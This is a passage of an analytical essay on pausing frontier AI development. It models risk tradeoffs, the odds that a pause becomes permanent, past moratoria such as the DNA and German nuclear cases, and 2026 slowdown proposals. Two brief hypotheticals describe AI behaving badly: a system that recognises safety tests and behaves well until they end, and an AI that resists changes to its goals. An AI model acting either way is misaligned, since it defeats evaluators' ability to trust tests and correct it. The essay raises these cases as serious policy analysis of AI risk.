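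In this model, the tests follow the research, so a pause in which nobody worked on safety would produce no new information. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. A company that had already promised its investors a launch date, for example, might run every test and ignore the failures.

### What tests could show during a pause

Evaluators could use a pause to find out what today's models can do, how often they disobey instructions in staged situations, and whether particular safeguards prevent this. They would have much more trouble measuring a small chance of catastrophe. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that a company's risk was below the AI Futures Project's suggested limit of 1 percent a month, they would need about 300 months of operation without a catastrophe. Even the longest delay Gan allows would give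 them only 30. Running 300 copies of a model for one month would not solve the problem, because all of them might share the same hidden flaw.

Assessors would therefore have to estimate the risk of catastrophe from milder failures, and nobody knows how to do that. Better evidence on how much protection safety research provides could also shorten a pause. Gan's policy starts with a year of safety research in case the research is less productive than the model assumes. If regulators knew the assumption was right, seven and a half months would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of service instead of 13 percent.

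Testing today's models also teaches us little about models that nobody has built. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the pause many public figures had called for in 2023 would have been premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The learning is a good argument against pausing too early. But the absence of serious harm is evidence that can produce weak optimism, because a model may behave safely only until it is capable enough to do otherwise.

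A dangerous system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Suppose that in Bostrom's model the systems that began with a risk of 80 percent or more always passed. A pass on the first test would then leave the estimated risk at about 41 percent instead of lowering it to 24. A failure would put the estimate lower than a pass would, at about 31 percent, because it would rule out the most dangerous systems. Evaluators would need evidence that is hard for a system to fake, such as an understanding of its internal workings, before treating a series of passes as a reason to end the pause.

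## When a temporary delay becomes permanent

The calculations so far assume that people will end a pause once waiting longer does more harm than good. If they never end it, humanity loses whatever advanced AI would have brought. Katja Grace doubts that later generations would give up something so valuable, and she may be right. But if a pause cuts a 20 percent risk to 10 percent, even a one in eight chance that it lasts forever can make launching immediately the better choice.

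### The chance that nobody lifts the pause

Let *p*₀ be the risk that an AI launched now destroys humanity and *p*₁ the risk after a pause. Let *q* now stand for the chance that nobody ever lifts the pause, rather than for a launch risk. A future without advanced AI is worth a share *u* of a good future with it, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. An immediate launch is then worth 1 − *p*₀, and a pause is worth

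(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁) + *qu*.

Pausing is better when

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *q*(1 − *p*₁ − *u*).

A pause is better than launching now if the gain in safety is greater than *q*, the chance that the pause becomes a permanent ban, multiplied by what the ban would take away. Suppose a pause cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent. If a future without AI is worth nothing, *q* must be below 11 percent. If it is worth half as much as a good future with AI, *q* must be below 25 percent. If it is worth more than 80 percent as much, even a permanent ban is better than launching now.

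The table gives the highest chance of permanence at which a pause is still worthwhile.

| Effect of the pause on risk | Future without AI worth nothing | Worth a quarter | Worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 33% | 50% | any |
| 20% to 10% | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| 20% to 19% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 5% to 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 5.3% |

These limits leave out the harm a pause does even if it ends. If 3.7 percent of people also die because of a five-year pause, the 11 percent limit falls to a little under 8 percent.

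The value of *u* depends on who counts and how much they discount the future. On Bostrom's figures, people alive today have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so *u* is about 3 percent, and a permanent ban would be almost as bad for them as extinction. Discounting at 3 percent a year raises *u* to 55 percent and the limit on *q* to 28 percent. On the impersonal view, *u* depends on how long humanity could survive without AI. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it would last about 1,000 years on average, a negligible share of a billion-year future. Someone who expects treaties and other technology to remove that hazard could put *u* much higher.

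"Never" also means different things on the two views. A 50-year ban is permanent for a 60-year-old but a delay for humanity, which would face about a 5 percent chance of some other catastrophe during the ban if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Someone who cares only about the living should therefore use a higher *q* than someone who cares mainly about the distant future.

A permanent ban could also happen without a pause. A serious accident might lead frightened governments to impose a much harsher ban than they would have chosen earlier. If the chance of a permanent ban without a pause is 5 percent, the limit on *q* rises from 11 to almost 16 percent.

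### Why people might keep extending a pause

Suppose a parliament votes every year on whether to lift a pause, and each vote has a 10 percent chance of success. The pause then has a 35 percent chance of lasting more than ten years, but only a 0.5 percent chance of lasting more than 50. If the chance of success instead falls each year by a tenth of its previous value, the pause has about a 36 percent chance of never ending. So a pause is likely to become permanent only if it gets harder to end the longer it lasts.

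A temporary delay could become permanent through repeated postponement. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Ordinary discounting would explain the swimmer's hesitation only if he discounted the future by about 50 percent a minute. Governments might likewise set a launch date years ahead and find a reason to postpone it each time it arrived.

Each new generation of decision-makers may also want to wait. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are never very old or very ill, so each group would rather leave the danger to the next. This could greatly lengthen a pause without making it permanent. If people aged 40 always decided, and the launch risk started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, his basic model implies a launch after about 27 years, at a risk of 1.2 percent. Most people who were over 60 at the start would be dead by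 then. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

Such a body would employ inspectors and officials whose jobs depended on the ban. Public feeling could harden too. Bostrom thinks a pause is more likely to end if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement wins it by making the idea of superintelligence shameful.

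The standard for ending a pause matters as much as who applies it. If regulators demand proof that a system is safe, and the system might be able to hide its intentions, nobody may ever meet the standard. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the means to slow AI down but warns against requiring formal proof or near-total consensus before work resumes. Carlsmith would instead weigh the benefit of each further period of delay against the danger it adds.

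In 2023 one opponent of an indefinite pause estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. That is not an estimate of *q*, because such restrictions could still end. The opponent mainly argues that sustaining them would require increasingly strict enforcement. The price of computing power has halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, a decade of progress could bring the price back down. Better software would also let people train the same AI on fewer chips. Governments would eventually have to monitor small research groups and perhaps home computers, which the opponent thinks would require a worldwide police state. Countries have not managed to close tax havens, although most would gain by doing so.

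One critic of this argument replied that people would abandon a pause before accepting such a state, and that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause comes from the shorter pauses it might produce. Another pointed out that a ban on nuclear tests does not stop physicists from studying how to build better power stations, and that a pause could likewise allow any forms of AI that experts find safe. The opponent of a pause had conceded from the start that the case against a brief one was much less certain.

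The first reply is a good reason to put *q* fairly low. If only a police state could make a ban last, most bans would collapse before they became permanent. Carlsmith's figures suggest that this could happen within a few years, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth as many chips as a paused leader would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth as many in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower under a pause, since fewer people would be doing the research. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could enforce a pause for at least a few years but doubts that it could last for decades.

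Opponents of a pause often argue both that some developers would evade it and that it would last forever. Either might happen, but the more likely they think evasion is, the less likely they should think a permanent ban is.

### Bostrom's list of failures

Becoming permanent is the last of 14 ways that Bostrom says a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Many of the others would make a pause less effective. Companies might fill in forms instead of reducing dangers, or their work might move to less careful developers and less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, AI research might shift to the military, which would have less public oversight and perhaps less skill at making the systems safe. A pause that came too early could look pointless and leave people unwilling to try again.

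A campaign for a pause could backfire even if it failed to bring one about. It might convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and so speed up the race to build it. If nobody heeded the warnings and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to those who gave them. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might respond by playing down the dangers and pushing safety researchers aside.

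Bostrom also expects an international agreement to tempt some countries to cheat and others to accuse them of cheating, perhaps starting a war. A recession caused by the pause could make people more hostile to one another, and the power to enforce the pause could be used for tyranny. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly use all the chips and ideas that had accumulated, and the world would have less experience with weaker systems.

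He gives no probabilities for any of this, and adds that even a failed campaign might raise funding for safety research. Supporters of a pause object that much of the list describes pauses that fail, which does little to show that hurrying is safer. They also point out that the world controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming a tyranny. Both points are fair, but a failed pause could still do harm if it gave careless developers the lead. In the formula, this kind of failure raises *p*₁, perhaps above *p*₀, in which case a pause would be a mistake even if it were certain to end.

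Many public figures called for a pause in 2023, nobody paused, and no catastrophe followed. Yet three years later, a much larger share of the industry is talking about slowing down. One unheeded call evidently doesn't have to discredit the next, though AI's rapid progress since 2023 probably contributed to the growing interest.

How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company uses up its lead on safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban longer still, because the work could not continue in any country. But the pause that is easiest to end also leaves the least time for safety work. In Bostrom's scenario with a burst of safety progress, a leader's pause of about four months lowers a 20 percent risk to 14 percent, and a 16-month international pause lowers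 it to 10.5 percent. If a future without AI is worth nothing, the international pause is better than the leader's pause only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 4 percent.

### What happened to earlier moratoria

Societies have stopped work on new technologies before, with very different results.

| What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | About 7 months, from July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists resumed most of the work under safety rules that matched the danger |
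| US funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 3 years and 2 months, from October 2014 to December 2017 | The government resumed funding, with a special review of risky proposals |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | At least 52 years, from 1973 | President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban in June 2025 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | From March 2011 | A three-month halt at the oldest reactors became a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 |

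The DNA moratorium ended quickly partly because the scientists who proposed it wanted to do the work. They had stopped only certain kinds of experiments and held a conference to decide on what terms to continue. The US government also had a replacement policy ready when it ended its pause on virus research, though in May 2025 Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for the most dangerous experiments.

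The supersonic ban limited speed instead of noise, so an aircraft quiet enough to disturb nobody would still have broken it. Few people could afford to fly on Concorde, and few companies had much to gain by fighting the rule. A ban on large AI models regardless of their safety could outlive its purpose in the same way.

Germany is the opponents' favourite example, but it is weak evidence that brief pauses become permanent by themselves. Its government announced a three-month halt after the accident at Fukushima in Japan and ended up with a ban, which returned the country to an earlier policy. Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, and a phase-out had been law since 2002. The government had extended the lives of the reactors only a few months before the accident. The case does show how quickly an accident can remove support for a technology. Such bans do not always last, either.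 Sweden decided in 1980 to phase out nuclear power and build no new reactors, but its parliament voted in 2010 to allow replacements.

A moratorium can also collapse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever made.

Two of the four cases in the table ended within about three years, and two lasted for more than a decade. The four are not a random sample of moratoria, since people remember and cite the cases that support their arguments. Even if they were, the true share that last could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Nobody can observe that a ban is permanent, only that it has not ended yet. We therefore cannot tell from these cases whether *q* for an AI pause is above or below 11 percent.

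AI has the support of eager customers, rich companies and rival governments, so a ban on it is unlikely to be forgotten as the ban on supersonic flight was. Public fear after an accident could still lead to something closer to Germany's nuclear phase-out.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, then restored access. The episode shows that a government can stop a leading AI product and later let it return. But these models were already finished, and restoring them required much less trust than letting companies build stronger ones would.

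### What an early launch could make permanent

Launching early can also close off choices for good through lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to change once established. An AI that ran much of the economy and resisted changes to its goals could preserve whatever values its developers gave it. If engineers had built such a system in 1800, it might have kept slavery going. A small group in control of the first superintelligence might also use it to rule everyone else without needing soldiers or workers who could refuse to obey.

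People who want faster progress answer that delay can entrench bad values too. A regime that halted technological progress for centuries might teach its citizens to see stagnation as natural. Some also think AI might develop better values than ours, so that waiting would preserve the worse ones. But people who keep control can still hand it over to AI later.

These outcomes belong in *p*₀ and *p*₁, since permanent tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose again that a pause cuts the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, the chance of permanent tyranny is 10 percent after an immediate launch but only 5 percent after the pause, because governments have used the delay to limit what any one group can do with AI. The total risk is then 28 percent with an immediate launch and 14.5 percent after the pause, and the limit on *q* rises from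 11 to almost 16 percent. But if the pause instead doubles the chance of tyranny to 20 percent, the total risk stays at 28 percent, even though the risk of extinction has halved.

Carlsmith takes seriously the risk that either ordinary AI development or international enforcement of a pause could concentrate power. Development could concentrate it in a company or a government, so even countries that doubt AI could escape control have a reason to support a pause if they fear that a rival will use AI to dominate them. Enforcement could concentrate power especially if all work moved into one project or one country used military superiority to police the others.

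A pause could become permanent partly because countries want to protect their AI secrets. Within one country, a neutral regulator can check a company's safety case without building AI itself, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft they do not make. Between the United States and China, an inspector who saw enough to judge a system might pass its methods to the other side. The countries would then have to share their secrets, accept weaker checks, or give up on approving new systems, which would leave no way to end the pause.

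Another risk is that a pause binding only democracies might let an authoritarian state take the lead and use AI to make its own rule permanent. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this danger. Amodei gives it as one reason for rejecting a pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Opportunities that expire

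Some opportunities to make AI safer are temporary. A careful developer can slow down without falling behind only while it has a lead. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of 2026 proposals for domestic regulation, American companies lead China's by four to eight months. If the American companies stopped, China would take longer than that to catch up, about a year, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

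A year of delay used now is not available later, and the timing greatly changes how much it reduces risk. In Bostrom's scenario, four months of research on the finished system lower a 20 percent risk by six percentage points. Four months of earlier research lower it by only about a third of a point, if that research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year. This is a good argument for saving a lead for later, but a company may lose its lead before then. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing to build a stronger model might simply give China a copy. Slowing development while improving security could leave American companies further ahead when the lead matters most.

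Waiting could also end the chance for gradual progress if companies keep accumulating chips. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, companies would have about a thousand times as much after five years, and could compress years of progress into a short time once a pause ended. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train new models, so the increase might be much smaller. The danger comes from lifting all the limits at once, whereas Gan's policy directs the extra computing power to safety research.

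Fear of such a jump could become a reason never to lift them. The AI Futures Project suggests "mutually assured compute destruction" for a long international agreement, so that a country that broke the agreement could not count on keeping its stored computing power. This might make the agreement more stable, but a false accusation of cheating would do much more harm.

Time to reach an agreement may also be running out. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that can fully automate software engineering, after which they expect progress to speed up sharply. The talks that led to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests took nearly five years. Talks that began now and took as long would finish in late 2031, after all of those dates. A one-year domestic slowdown might not delay AI long enough for such talks to finish, but it would give negotiators more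 time and test the inspection methods an agreement would need.

An agreement might be easier to keep than people expect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players who do better by racing whatever their rivals do. Carlsmith gives an example in which countries do not face that problem. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Rushing is safer for you if your rival is rushing, but if your rival waits, rushing raises your own citizens' risk of death by 40 percentage points. An agreement then requires each side to trust that the other is waiting, but does not require either to act against its own interests.

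The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger or if going slowly achieves little. But where it applies, a country that assumes its rival will never cooperate may end the chance of cooperation by its own behaviour.

### How the 2026 proposals limit delay

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter avoids the problem for now because it doesn't yet delay anything. Mowshowitz gives its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the tools that would be needed to slow AI development deliberately. The letter sets no length for a slowdown and no condition for starting one. It aims to create the option of slowing down, which would sacrifice little compared with a pause, but the same inspectors and monitoring could later enforce a long ban as easily as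 a short one.

Amodei proposes requiring a company to wait briefly after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law Amodei wants would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

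A wait like this has almost no chance of becoming permanent on its own, because it ends on a known date and companies can keep working with older models in the meantime. For the same reasons, it may do little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might lead to dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six of the waits in the proposed law add up to between 12 and 18 months. That is close to the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, but only if each wait delays the next model by its full length.

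If they did, and AI would prevent every death, the legal waits would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points to make up for the deaths they caused. Amodei's plan does not cap the wait at 90 days. He says that federal law should mainly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports this passage. A state could therefore set a much longer wait, or one with no end.

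The think tank IFP would slow development only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of serious risk. Companies would then have to move resources from the dangerous work to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. Waiting for the threshold to be crossed prevents a delay that turns out to be unnecessary. A regulator would still need a clear rule for letting the work resume, or crossing the threshold once could hold it back indefinitely.

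The simplest of the AI Futures Project's four options is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which it regards as a stopgap until regulators have rules that allow training to resume. Another would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. In Gan's model, cutting the share for capability research from half to 5 percent would slow that research to about a third of its former speed. But if total computing power kept doubling every six months, the 5 percent would be as large as the original half after about 20 months. A fixed limit therefore slows development only temporarily unless regulators keep tightening it.

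Regulators could instead forbid companies to use any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. This would slow development most when models were improving fastest and would matter little if they were improving slowly. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule without giving up much.

The fourth option, the monthly cap on each company's risk, has no time limit of its own. Development stays slow until outside assessors believe the risk is low enough. The rule is meant to slow development when the risk is too high, but it could become a permanent ban if the risk is low and nobody can show this. For a domestic slowdown, the AI Futures Project relies on competition to prevent that, since the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. An international agreement would remove that pressure, and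 the group expects such an agreement could last for years or even decades.

Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which end a rule automatically unless governments renew it, and oversight by several independent bodies. A sunset clause might end a pause before AI was safe, but it could still be worth having. Suppose an open-ended pause would cut the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent but had a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. If a sunset clause lowered that chance to 2 percent, and a future without AI were worth nothing, the clause would be worthwhile even if the launch risk after the pause were 17 percent. But if a legislature renewed the pause every year without looking at the evidence, the pause would in effect be permanent despite the clause.
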